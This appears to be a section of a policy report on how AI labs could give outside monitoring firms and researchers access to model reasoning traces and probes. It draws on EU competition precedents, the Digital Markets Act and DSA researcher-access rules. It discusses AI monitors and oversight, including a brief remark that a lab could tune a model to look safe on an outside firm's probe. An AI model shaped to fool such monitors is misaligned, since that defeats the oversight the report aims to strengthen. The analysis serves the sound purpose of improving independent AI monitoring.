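Labs could offer hosted probes and prompts now, with planted cases and signed logs as checks, and move the probes and prompts into enclaves later. They would still have to keep the traces, because a score covers only the question the firm thought of before the run, and investigators usually have new questions after an incident.

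## What do interoperability remedies teach?

A lab is free to host an outside firm's monitor or to refuse. Competition authorities have long dealt with such refusals by companies whose products others need to connect to. Sometimes they impose an interoperability remedy, an order that a dominant firm let outside products connect to its own. The closest precedent for AI monitoring is the dispute over security software for Windows. Antivirus firms, like third-party monitors, look for problems inside a product owned by another company, which may sell a competing service.

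### When a firm loses the right to refuse

Companies can normally choose whom they deal with. In the EU, the main exception is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (formerly Article 82 of the EC Treaty), which forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. According to Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026), the European Commission, which enforces the article, divides a case into three stages. It first asks whether the firm is dominant, and then whether the firm's conduct distorts effective competition. Finally, the firm can defend itself by showing that the conduct was objectively necessary or made the market more efficient.

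Courts have been reluctant to order sharing. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery service. The Court of Justice held that the rival could refuse unless its service was indispensable. It noted that newspapers could also reach readers through shops and the post.

In its Microsoft judgment, the Court of First Instance (2007) listed three conditions for finding a refusal to license intellectual property unlawful. The product must be indispensable for business on a neighbouring market. The refusal must exclude any effective competition there, and it must prevent the appearance of a new product that consumers might want. Even then, the firm can refuse if it has an objective justification.

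A later case about a car app made the test easier to meet when a company seeks access to some platforms. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, which helps drivers find charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, the system that puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, saying at first that it had templates only for media and messaging apps, so no others were compatible. It later cited security and the resources needed to create a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than 102 million euros.

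Google appealed, and the Italian court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Under that court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), an outsider doesn't have to prove that access is indispensable if the dominant firm built its platform for outsiders to use. Access need only make the outsider's app more attractive to consumers, though the authority must still assess whether the refusal hinders competition. If the firm has no template for that kind of app, it can refuse access when creating one would be technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise it must create the template within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate price. Italy's Council of State then upheld the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM’s decision*.

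The European Commission's new guidelines (2026) treat restrictions on access separately from outright refusals to supply. Their market-share threshold for dominance matters for AI labs. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), dominance is generally unlikely below 40 per cent, though the Commission doesn't rule it out. The guidelines bind only the Commission, but the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* notes that they may also guide national courts and authorities.

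### Microsoft's server protocols

In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft more than 497 million euros. Part of the case concerned work group servers, the machines that handle files, printers and user accounts for an office. Microsoft made Windows, which ran on most office PCs, and also sold server software. From October 1998 it had refused to give competing server makers the information they needed to make their products work properly with Windows networks.

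The Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the specifications of its protocols, the rules by which the machines exchange messages, but not the source code. Microsoft objected that competitors could then clone its products, but the Court of First Instance rejected this argument in 2007. Competitors needed to connect to Windows on an equal footing so that they could sell servers that differed from Microsoft's in other ways. The Court also found that Microsoft had not shown that disclosure would significantly reduce its incentive to innovate.

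The judgment came nine years after the refusal began. Even after the 2004 order, Microsoft and the Commission argued over the quality of the documentation Microsoft handed over. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft another 280.5 million euros for documenting the protocols inadequately, as Directions on Microsoft's *New EU Fine and Other Legal News* (2006) reports. A lab could comply just as badly by sending a monitor scores without explaining what they measure or how often they are wrong.

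The Commission lost one part of the 2007 case. It had ordered Microsoft to accept a monitoring trustee with access to its staff, premises, documents and source code, at Microsoft's expense and with no time limit. Outside companies could also ask the trustee to act. The Court annulled this because the law didn't allow the Commission to delegate such investigative powers to a third party. A regulator will therefore need explicit legal authority to place an evaluator inside an unwilling lab.

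### The fight over the Windows kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's hardware. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user space. If a program crashes in user space, the rest of the computer keeps working, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole machine. Software in the kernel can also see and control everything else on the computer, so antivirus firms wanted their products to run there. Some of them altered the kernel itself, which is called patching.

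In the 64-bit versions of Windows Vista, Microsoft used a protection called PatchGuard to stop software from modifying the Windows kernel. Symantec complained to the European authorities. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reports that McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times* accusing Microsoft of shutting security firms out of vital parts of Windows. McAfee's chief executive argued that independent firms had none of the conflicts of interest that come with owning the operating system. Third-party AI monitors can make the same argument about labs.

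The security firms also had a commercial interest, and they did not always describe the change fairly. Channel Insider's *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* points out that McAfee's letter gave the impression that all versions had changed, when Microsoft had left the 32-bit versions alone, largely because firms such as McAfee relied on patching them. Symantec demanded only the same access that Microsoft's own products had.

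Under pressure from the Commission, Microsoft promised in October 2006 to give security firms a way to work with the protected kernel. About a week later, CDRinfo reported McAfee's complaint that Microsoft had not yet done so. Microsoft then published draft interfaces, which its executive Ben Fathi defended in Computerwoche's *Fathi on draft API release for PatchGuard*. He said that nobody could turn PatchGuard off, and that security firms could extend the kernel's functions through documented interfaces but not modify the kernel itself. His reason was that each new version of Windows broke programs that relied on undocumented parts of the system.

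In Computerwoche's *Microsoft releases first draft of PatchGuard APIs*, the industry analyst Roger Kay praised Microsoft for asking the security firms what they really needed and meeting those needs without letting them "fiddle with the kernel". A hosted probe is a similar compromise between a monitoring firm and a lab.

### What Microsoft promised in 2009

In December 2009 Microsoft gave the Commission a public undertaking on interoperability, without admitting that it had broken the law. In paragraph 42, it promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products call on and to make them available to competing security products (Microsoft, 2009). It would publish the documentation openly unless doing so created a security risk, in which case it would license the interfaces to security vendors royalty-free and on fair, non-discriminatory terms.

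The undertaking thus treats security as a reason to restrict publication, but not to deny vendors access. Similarly, most of a lab's reasons for hiding reasoning traces apply more strongly to the public than to a vetted monitor.

Other terms dealt with the ways in which a promise of access can fail:

- **Timing.** Microsoft had to provide the interfaces as soon as it gave outsiders the first stable test version of a product, so competitors could adapt before the release.
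- **Testing.** For the broader interoperability information, Microsoft had to share the tests and tools it used to check that its own products worked together.
- **Accuracy.** It had to guarantee that this information was complete and accurate, for no more than a nominal fee.
- **Enforcement.** Companies that took a licence could go to court or to arbitration, without waiting for the Commission.
- **Duration.** Microsoft could end the undertaking after ten years if it gave a year's notice.

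The first of these terms would be especially useful to AI monitors. A monitoring firm that saw a new model's traces during testing could remeasure its own false-alarm rate before customers switched their agents to that model.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed both the software and Windows. CrowdStrike corrected the file 78 minutes later, but many computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, and someone had to repair each one individually. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Blames 2009 EU Agreement For World’s Biggest IT Outage* reports that the outage affected an estimated 8.5 million computers and disrupted tens of thousands of flights, hospital appointments and businesses.

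A Microsoft spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company could not legally wall off Windows the way Apple walls off its system, because in 2009 it had agreed to give security firms the same access it has itself. Ben Thompson took Microsoft's side in his newsletter, Stratechery, arguing that Microsoft had known since Vista that outsiders should stay out of the kernel, but that regulators had kept it from changing the old design. Apple already kept outside software out of its kernel, so the faulty file didn't affect its computers.

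Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had anticipated this argument. He warned that Microsoft would use the outage to exclude competitors, and that a world relying on Microsoft alone for security would have worse days. He noted that Microsoft had also made serious security mistakes, and that when a provider checks its own product, failures may go unnoticed. Everyone could see that CrowdStrike's software had failed, but users may never find out that a security system has let intruders read their e-mail.

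The wording of the undertaking supports only part of Microsoft's defence. Paragraph 42 requires equal access to whatever interfaces Microsoft's security products use, with no exception that would have let Microsoft keep its own products in the kernel and remove everyone else's. But it doesn't mention the kernel, so Microsoft could have built an interface in user space, moved its own products there and offered competitors the same terms. Microsoft could also have ended the undertaking from December 2019, more than four years before the outage.

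CrowdStrike also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the EU. As Thompson acknowledges, it didn't test the file properly and sent it to all its customers at once. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the computers that eventually crashed, it might have limited the damage to about 85,000 of them. The undertaking helped preserve a risky arrangement, but Microsoft and CrowdStrike could both have reduced the risk without locking competitors out.

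Microsoft began to do this after the outage. It met security firms in autumn 2024 and started building a platform that lets their products run outside the kernel. In June 2025 it announced a private preview for July, open to partners such as CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne and Sophos, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2025). Dozens of security firms had commented on the engineering, and CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* quotes Microsoft as saying that the process had to be "equal and transparent".

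The private preview is the last stage that Microsoft has clearly documented. It is unclear whether security products could work entirely through the new platform by late 2026, or how many vendors had moved their products out of the kernel. Competition could suffer even if the engineering succeeds. In *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows*, the head of a Microsoft reseller told CRN that he could see less need for outside security tools if Microsoft's own were powerful enough. The new arrangement would be fair only if Microsoft's security software had no better view of the computer than its competitors' software.

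### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, according to the think tank Bruegel (2026). The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to work faster by setting rules in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Once the Commission designates a gatekeeper, nobody needs to prove dominance or harm to competition.

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to give outside companies free and effective interoperability with the same features that its own services or hardware can use. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of the system, but they must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

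The European Commission can issue a specification decision that tells a gatekeeper how to comply, without accusing it of a breach or imposing a fine. On 19 March 2025 it issued two for Apple. One covers nine iPhone features for connected devices such as watches and headphones (European Commission, *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025*, 2025). For example, only an Apple Watch could show iPhone notifications with images and let the wearer choose which apps sent them. Apple now has to offer other makers the same functions, at no charge and with no extra steps for the user. When Apple improves one of the nine features for itself, it must give other makers the improvement too.

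The other decision concerns requests for features that Apple hasn't opened yet. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* sets out the procedure:

1. A developer can ask Apple for a technical reference on how a feature works for Apple's own products. Apple then shares the answer with all developers.
2. Apple decides within 20 working days whether a request is eligible. If it refuses, it has to give clear reasons and tell the Commission.
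3. The developer has 15 working days to ask for an internal review, and Apple's review board has 30 to decide.
4. If they still disagree, an independent conciliator hears the case within three months. The recommendation binds them only if both accept it. Apple pays the conciliation costs of small and medium-sized companies.
5. If Apple accepts the request, it sends a project plan within 40 working days and releases the result within 24 months at most.

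A developer whom Apple turns down could therefore wait about six months for a recommendation that Apple is free to reject. A headphone maker might tolerate this, but a lab could replace its model while an AI monitoring firm waited.

Apple must also keep confidential information from these requests away from the teams that make its own products. AI monitors need similar protection, so that the team training a lab's next model can't tune it to look safe on an outside firm's probe.

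Apple has challenged both decisions in the EU's General Court. It argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and breached the Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). Apple says that "data-hungry" companies such as Meta would benefit at the expense of users' privacy. In a related case, it told the court that the DMA places "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens" on gatekeepers. The privacy concern has some basis, because one of the nine features gives connected devices the names and passwords of Wi-Fi networks saved on the phone, and a list of networks can show where someone has been. The Commission answers that Apple can apply the same user permissions to outsiders' devices as to its own.

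On 8 July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its status as a gatekeeper. The General Court found Apple's objection to the interoperability rule inadmissible, so it did not decide whether the rule is lawful, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained. Later that month, *Legal Corner* (2026), from the free software campaign group FSFE, noted that Apple's case against the specification decision was still open.

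### Google and rival AI assistants

In January 2026 the Commission opened similar proceedings on Google's Android to help AI assistants that compete with Google's Gemini. Its final decision, on 16 July, covers 11 features. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, rival assistants will be able to respond to a spoken wake word, read what is on the screen with the user's consent, and operate other apps in the background. Google has until August 2027 to open most of these features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

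An assistant that can operate a banking app could do more damage than a pair of headphones, so Google may require assistants to meet privacy, security and integrity standards for five sensitive features, including control of other apps. The conditions must be objective and the same for everyone. Google must publish draft terms by February 2027 and decide each application within four weeks. Independent bodies as well as Google will certify assistants.

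Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for giving Google power over its competitors. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and chooses the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause severe and immediate harm, but the decision sets no clear standard for that evidence. Some conditions are hard to test, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".

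The Commission had been much stricter with Apple. It said Apple could not refuse companies merely because it didn't trust them, since trust is a subjective judgment that nobody else can verify. It also distinguished system integrity, which the DMA accepts as a reason for restrictions, from security and privacy more generally. *Keeping the Gate* suggests the Commission may see AI agents as a different kind of risk, which would explain the change but leave the two decisions in tension.

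The article also objects that the final decision's technical requirements are less precise than the April draft's. The draft required Google to open particular programming interfaces, but the final decision often requires only that outsiders be able to achieve a result. A promised result is harder for outsiders to check than a published interface, which they can call to see whether it behaves as documented. Google will also publish fewer of its progress reports than the draft required, so the Commission will have to do more of the checking. But a rule that names a particular interface can go out of date. A rule for AI monitors could require labs to deliver the result and to publish the interface they use to do so.

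Google has asked the General Court to annul the decision, in an action Digital Policy Alert dates to 28 September 2026. Even if the court causes no delay, the first deadline for the features will come about 18 months after the proceedings opened.

### Parity and its limits

Parity is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to work out which signals are useful. The owner has already decided that by building them into its own products. If a lab adds a new probe to its monitors, a parity rule covers the probe without anyone rewriting the rule.

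The scope of parity depends on what the regulator compares. Microsoft's undertaking refers to interfaces that its security *products* use. Under similar wording, a lab that kept its probes for internal use and sold no monitoring product would owe outsiders nothing. Article 6(7) is wider because it covers features that the gatekeeper's services can use. But if parity applied only to signals the lab computes on the same traffic, the billing company's monitor would get no probe scores when the lab runs probes only on its own agents. A rule covering every signal the lab relies on for any agent built on the same model would give outsiders more, but the lab would then have to compute signals for customers that it doesn't compute today.

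A firm can also achieve parity by reducing its own access. That was good for the Windows kernel, if Microsoft's security products moved out of it along with everyone else's, but it would be bad if a lab stopped reading its agents' reasoning to avoid sharing it. A parity rule therefore also needs a minimum level of access.

A monitoring firm that receives the same signals as the lab may still get worse results, because the lab knows how it trained the model, which probes fail on unfamiliar inputs and what a strange phrase in a trace usually means. Microsoft's duty to share its tests suggests a partial remedy, in which labs give monitoring firms the labelled examples and error rates used for the labs' own monitors.

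### Who pays

The precedents differ on price. Article 6(7) requires free access to an operating system's features, and Microsoft licensed its restricted security interfaces without royalties. The Android Auto ruling allows a reasonable charge for building something new. A separate decision of July 2026 lets Google charge search engines and AI chatbots for search data according to a formula, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) reports.

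These differences make sense if prices follow costs. A lab has already produced a reasoning trace and charged the customer for the tokens in it, so sending it to the customer's monitor costs almost nothing extra. Hosting a monitor uses processors and engineers' time, so a lab could fairly charge for it.

High charges for access can have the same effect as refusing it. Suppose a lab sells its own monitoring for $5,000 a month per customer and charges outside firms $4,500 for the signals. A firm that spends $1,000 per customer on computing and staff has to charge at least $5,500 to break even. It will lose customers to the lab even if the lab spends $2,000 to do the same work. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and the Commission's new guidelines have a section on it.

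### Do labs and monitors compete?

Competition law tests for harm to competition, so it fits AI monitoring poorly where labs and monitors don't compete. A lab that sells a model to a bank gains no market share in monitoring by hiding the model's reasoning, unless it sells monitoring too. The lab may want to hide embarrassing behaviour, but a court may consider that motive irrelevant.

Some overlap already exists, since Google's misuse probes come with Gemini. If OpenAI packaged its internal monitors as a product, its position would resemble Microsoft's when Microsoft began offering its own antivirus software for Windows. Companies that make live monitors, such as Apollo with Watcher, could then make the familiar complaint that the platform's owner had kept the best signals for its own product.

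Independent researchers and evaluators who spend a few months inside the lab would have no such complaint, because they sell nothing that competes with it. Competition law therefore offers them little help, however valuable their work is to the public.

### Can a lab be dominant?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same business customers, who can also run open-weight models if they accept weaker performance. If a court defined the market as models for AI agents, it might find that no firm is dominant. The Commission's threshold of a 40 per cent market share would not be decisive, but a claimant would find it hard to prove that a lab with a smaller share was dominant.

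The market may be narrower for a monitoring firm. To watch an agent built on Claude, the firm needs Claude's signals, and only Anthropic can provide them. The Court of Justice defined a market this way in *Hugin* (1979), accepting that a maker of cash registers dominated the supply of spare parts for its own machines because independent repair firms could not get them elsewhere. It still annulled the Commission's decision, because the maker's refusal to supply parts did not affect trade between member states.

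A lab would reply that customers know what a model reveals before they choose it, and could choose a more open competitor if monitoring mattered enough to them. But a customer who switches labs may find the raw reasoning hidden there too, which weakens the argument. Still, similar policies alone don't make several companies jointly dominant, and each lab can cite its own fear of copying as a reason for hiding the reasoning.

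If a claimant established dominance, the Android Auto ruling would probably help it more than the Microsoft judgment. Traces are hard to call indispensable because monitors can work without them, but they make a monitor more attractive to buyers. Labs also built their programming interfaces for outside developers. A lab could refuse raw traces on security grounds, but it would have to explain why it could not build something safer, such as a hosted monitor. The test in the ruling is whether a suitable template would compromise the platform, so a safe design weakens the excuse for refusing.

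The DMA does not currently provide a ready way to require frontier labs to give safety monitors access. MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025) lists seven gatekeepers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Google is one, but the services the Commission listed in July 2026 include Android and Search, not Gemini.

### What opening a model puts at risk

Opening a model carries different risks from opening an operating system. The table compares four kinds of access.

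| Access | What the outsider can do | Worst accident | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security software in the Windows kernel | Run code with full privileges | Crashes on every computer it protects | Control of those computers |
| An AI assistant on Android | Read the screen and operate apps | Unwanted messages or purchases | Users' personal data |
| Raw reasoning traces | Read text | Missed or false warnings | Material for copying the model, and customers' data |
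| A hosted monitor that can block actions | Stop an agent | Agents halting at many companies at once | Scores, if the lab keeps the traces secure |

A monitor that only reads traces cannot crash the agent, so in this respect it is much safer than software in the kernel. But if the monitor can block actions, a fault in it can stop the agent. If one firm protected agents at a thousand companies and sent every company a faulty update, all the agents might stop in the same minute. The firm should test each update on a few customers first.

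Copying is the bigger problem. A competitor that learned Microsoft's protocols still had to write its own server software. Sharing reasoning traces exposes more of the product, because another company can train a model on them.

The DMA's exception would not clearly cover the danger of a competitor copying a model, because it protects the integrity of the system, and copying a model does not impair how it works. On the strict reading that the Commission applied to Apple, a lab might have no defence against a monitor with poor security. The search-data decision is a better guide because it deals with data that a recipient could misuse. It requires Google to anonymise what it shares and lets Google check in advance whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. A rule for AI monitors would need a similar exception for copying, with conditions that someone other than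 the lab can verify.

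## What do platform rules on researcher access teach?

Competition law does little to help independent researchers, but the EU has given them a separate right to data from online platforms. Before that, social media companies had opened their data to researchers and then closed it again, which they could do because the access was voluntary. AI labs today give researchers access on a similarly voluntary basis.

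### Access that companies could withdraw

Facebook once let outside apps collect data about their users and their users' friends. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz that used this access. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that it had exposed the data of up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook found out in 2015, told both to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. When newspapers exposed the affair in 2018, Facebook restricted its interfaces for everyone, including researchers who had followed the rules.

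A lab that handed over reasoning traces in return for a bare promise not to train on them would be repeating Facebook's mistake.

New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers. An FTC official then told Facebook that the order didn't prevent it from allowing good-faith research, but his letter did not require Facebook to restore the accounts. Like the billing company, the volunteers wanted an outsider to examine a service they used, and the company running the service could prevent this.

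Data that platforms share voluntarily can also be wrong. In 2021 Facebook apologised to researchers for a dataset that had left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, had noticed the problem only because the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published.

*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts how Twitter, now called X, withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023, and how Meta, Facebook's owner, closed the research tool CrowdTangle the next year. Twitter's academic programme had allowed 10 million posts a month. *Wired* reported that the new business packages started at $42,000 a month. CrowdTangle had shown which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and journalists had used it to publish rankings that embarrassed Meta. Its replacement is open only to academic and non-profit researchers who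 apply.

Boutopoulou worries that access is shrinking as the need for independent evidence grows. In August 2026 Meta agreed to new protections for American teenagers, and she asks who will be able to check whether they work. Anthropic also reduced access, though to a lesser extent, when it switched from full reasoning to summaries.

### How Article 40 works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on the duties of online services. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 40, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, gives researchers two ways to get data from these companies.

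| | Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Public data, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at a research organisation | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies |
| Who approves the request | A national regulator | In practice, the platform |
| What they can get | Data the research needs | Anything publicly accessible on the service, in real time where technically possible |
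| Permitted purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU, and assessing what the platform does about them | Understanding systemic risks in the EU |

The systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors and health. The purpose test excludes much ordinary scholarship. A linguist who wanted TikTok's data to study dialects would fail it unless she could connect her research to one of these risks.

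The article left the procedure for non-public data to a later regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. Together they work like this:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal. The regulator that decides is the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform is established, which for most large platforms is Ireland. Researchers can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards it.
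2. The coordinator checks seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that the data is necessary and proportionate, use it only for the permitted purpose and publish their results free of charge.
3. Within 80 working days, the coordinator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
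4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds. Either it doesn't have the data, or handing the data over would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose another way to meet the request.
5. The coordinator decides within 15 days. If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator doesn't have to take part and keeps the final say. The platform can also go to court.

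Approval covers only one research project. The coordinator can end access if a researcher stops meeting the conditions, but must first let the researcher respond.

If every step took the maximum time allowed, the application, the request for mediation, the choice of a mediator and the mediation would take 80 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 145 working days. Adding the two 15-day periods gives roughly 33 weeks, or more than seven months, before any lawsuit.

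The delegated regulation also addresses ways a platform could technically comply but still hinder the research. The platform must supply codebooks and logs of changes so that researchers can interpret the data. It can't restrict standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research, unless the coordinator's request specifies the restriction. OpenAI imposed a roughly similar restriction when it asked METR to use only OpenAI's models to monitor GPT-5 transcripts with visible reasoning.

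For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. Its operator must log access and provide enough computing power for the project. Under the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations are not a ground for automatic refusal, though they can justify changing how the platform provides the data. Similarly, an AI lab's fear of copying could justify making the monitoring firm work on the lab's servers, but not refusing it access.

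### One year of Article 40

A team of researchers applied for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of them had rehearsed the procedure in a pilot. They were refused on 19 February 2026, after around 80 working days. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the application failed on five of the seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests and data security. Most first-time applicants will probably do just as badly, since this team included people who had rehearsed the process.

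The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about two for each service then covered by the DSA's strictest rules. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained any data, though the process was improving.

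It is unclear whether anyone has since. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. But according to Bruns's notes on a 16 September talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, no application for non-public data had succeeded (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data. Either way, the first 10 months produced very little research.

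Some of the delay is to be expected in a new system. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) predicted that the first requests would be slow because researchers, regulators, data protection officers and platforms would have different expectations. It also says that less wealthy researchers need data to win grants, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help it takes to apply for data.

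A harder problem is that researchers must justify requests for data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) explains that applicants must show that specific data is necessary, but may not know enough about the platform's records to specify it. The delegated regulation is meant to fix this by requiring each platform to publish a catalogue of its data. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data it omits. Weller described the catalogues published so far as superficial.

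Platforms themselves handle researchers' applications for public data, which ought to be easier to get because anyone can already see it. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) lists complaints of inconsistent vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms read the purpose test very narrowly and rejected applications, arguing that the researchers' projects did not deal exclusively with systemic risks in the EU. Researchers who get access may receive different data from what ordinary users see, because the platforms decide which formats, account types and older records to include.

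### Enforcement

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms had banned researchers from collecting public posts automatically. The investigation began in December 2023, and the Commission approved X's compliance plan 31 months later, in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

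The fine also led to a diplomatic dispute. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released a document about the fine and presented it as a "secret censorship ruling". X has asked the EU's courts to annul the decision, and the US government has said it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. An EU rule on access to American AI labs would probably meet at least as much resistance, since the White House already treats the copying of American models as a threat from abroad.

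Other cases have moved slowly too. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to obtain. The companies could respond before it made a final decision. The Commission's May 2026 list of its enforcement work included open proceedings, binding promises from the Chinese shopping site AliExpress and the fine on X, but no final decision against Meta or TikTok.

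Some researchers have tried suing instead. In February 2025, 17 days before the German election, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, public data about the election. After X objected, the court withdrew the order because it found the matter was not urgent enough. Peers notes that EU case law has not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA in court. A monitoring firm would need a clear answer, because it could lose its customers long before a regulator finished an investigation.

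### ChatGPT as a search engine

Article 40 will soon apply to an AI lab. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

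Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT this covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. Even if it doesn't, they argue, researchers could still examine the model's training and design, because these affect the information that the search function delivers.

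A vetted researcher could plausibly ask for a sample of ChatGPT's reasoning traces about which news sites to trust. OpenAI would probably object that the traces are trade secrets. It would then have to propose an alternative, such as a secure room or a classifier that runs on its servers, and the Irish coordinator would decide. Nobody has tested this, but it would be the first time a regulator rather than the lab decided whether an outsider could read a model's reasoning.

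This would not help the billing company. Its agent uses a model through OpenAI's programming interface, and the company is worried about a wrong invoice, not a threat to elections or public health. The threshold also suits agents poorly because it counts people. A lab whose agents ran the accounts of 50,000 companies could do a lot of damage with far fewer than 45 million users.

### American proposals and safe harbours

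The US has no equivalent of Article 40, and Congress did not pass either of two bills on researcher access. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023. Under that bill, researchers would have applied to the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, and platforms would have had to supply data for the projects it approved. The FTC would have enforced the rules. The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, a 2022 House bill, would have set up an FTC office to certify researchers.

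US officials have noticed the parallel with AI. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, cites the EU's Digital Services Act as a law that treats researcher access as indispensable. It also warns of risks to labs' security and to the privacy of people in the data, and concludes that someone would have to vet researchers. The agency was also concerned that researchers could face claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

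A safe harbour deals with that last danger by promising not to punish people for research done in good faith. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Most of the protection covered traditional security flaws, such as a way to break into someone's account. A researcher who got a model to explain how to build a cyberweapon could still lose her account or face a lawsuit. Some companies also kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

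Klyman and colleagues, who include academics at Stanford and Princeton, propose two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the US, companies can threaten researchers with laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protection. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also agrees not to suspend or slow down vetted researchers' accounts. Klyman and colleagues want impartial reviewers to handle applications, because companies that choose their own researchers may favour friendly ones. They also want lawmakers to require these protections if companies won't offer them voluntarily.

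Criminals and distillers might claim to be researchers. Under the brief's approach, protection depends on conduct that someone can check afterwards, so a person who broke the law or didn't report the flaw responsibly would lose it. That works reasonably well for a lawsuit, which comes after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a lab that waited to see whether 20,000 suspicious accounts reported a flaw would already have lost the data. The technical safe harbour therefore needs vetting in advance or a quick appeal, as Klyman and colleagues acknowledge.

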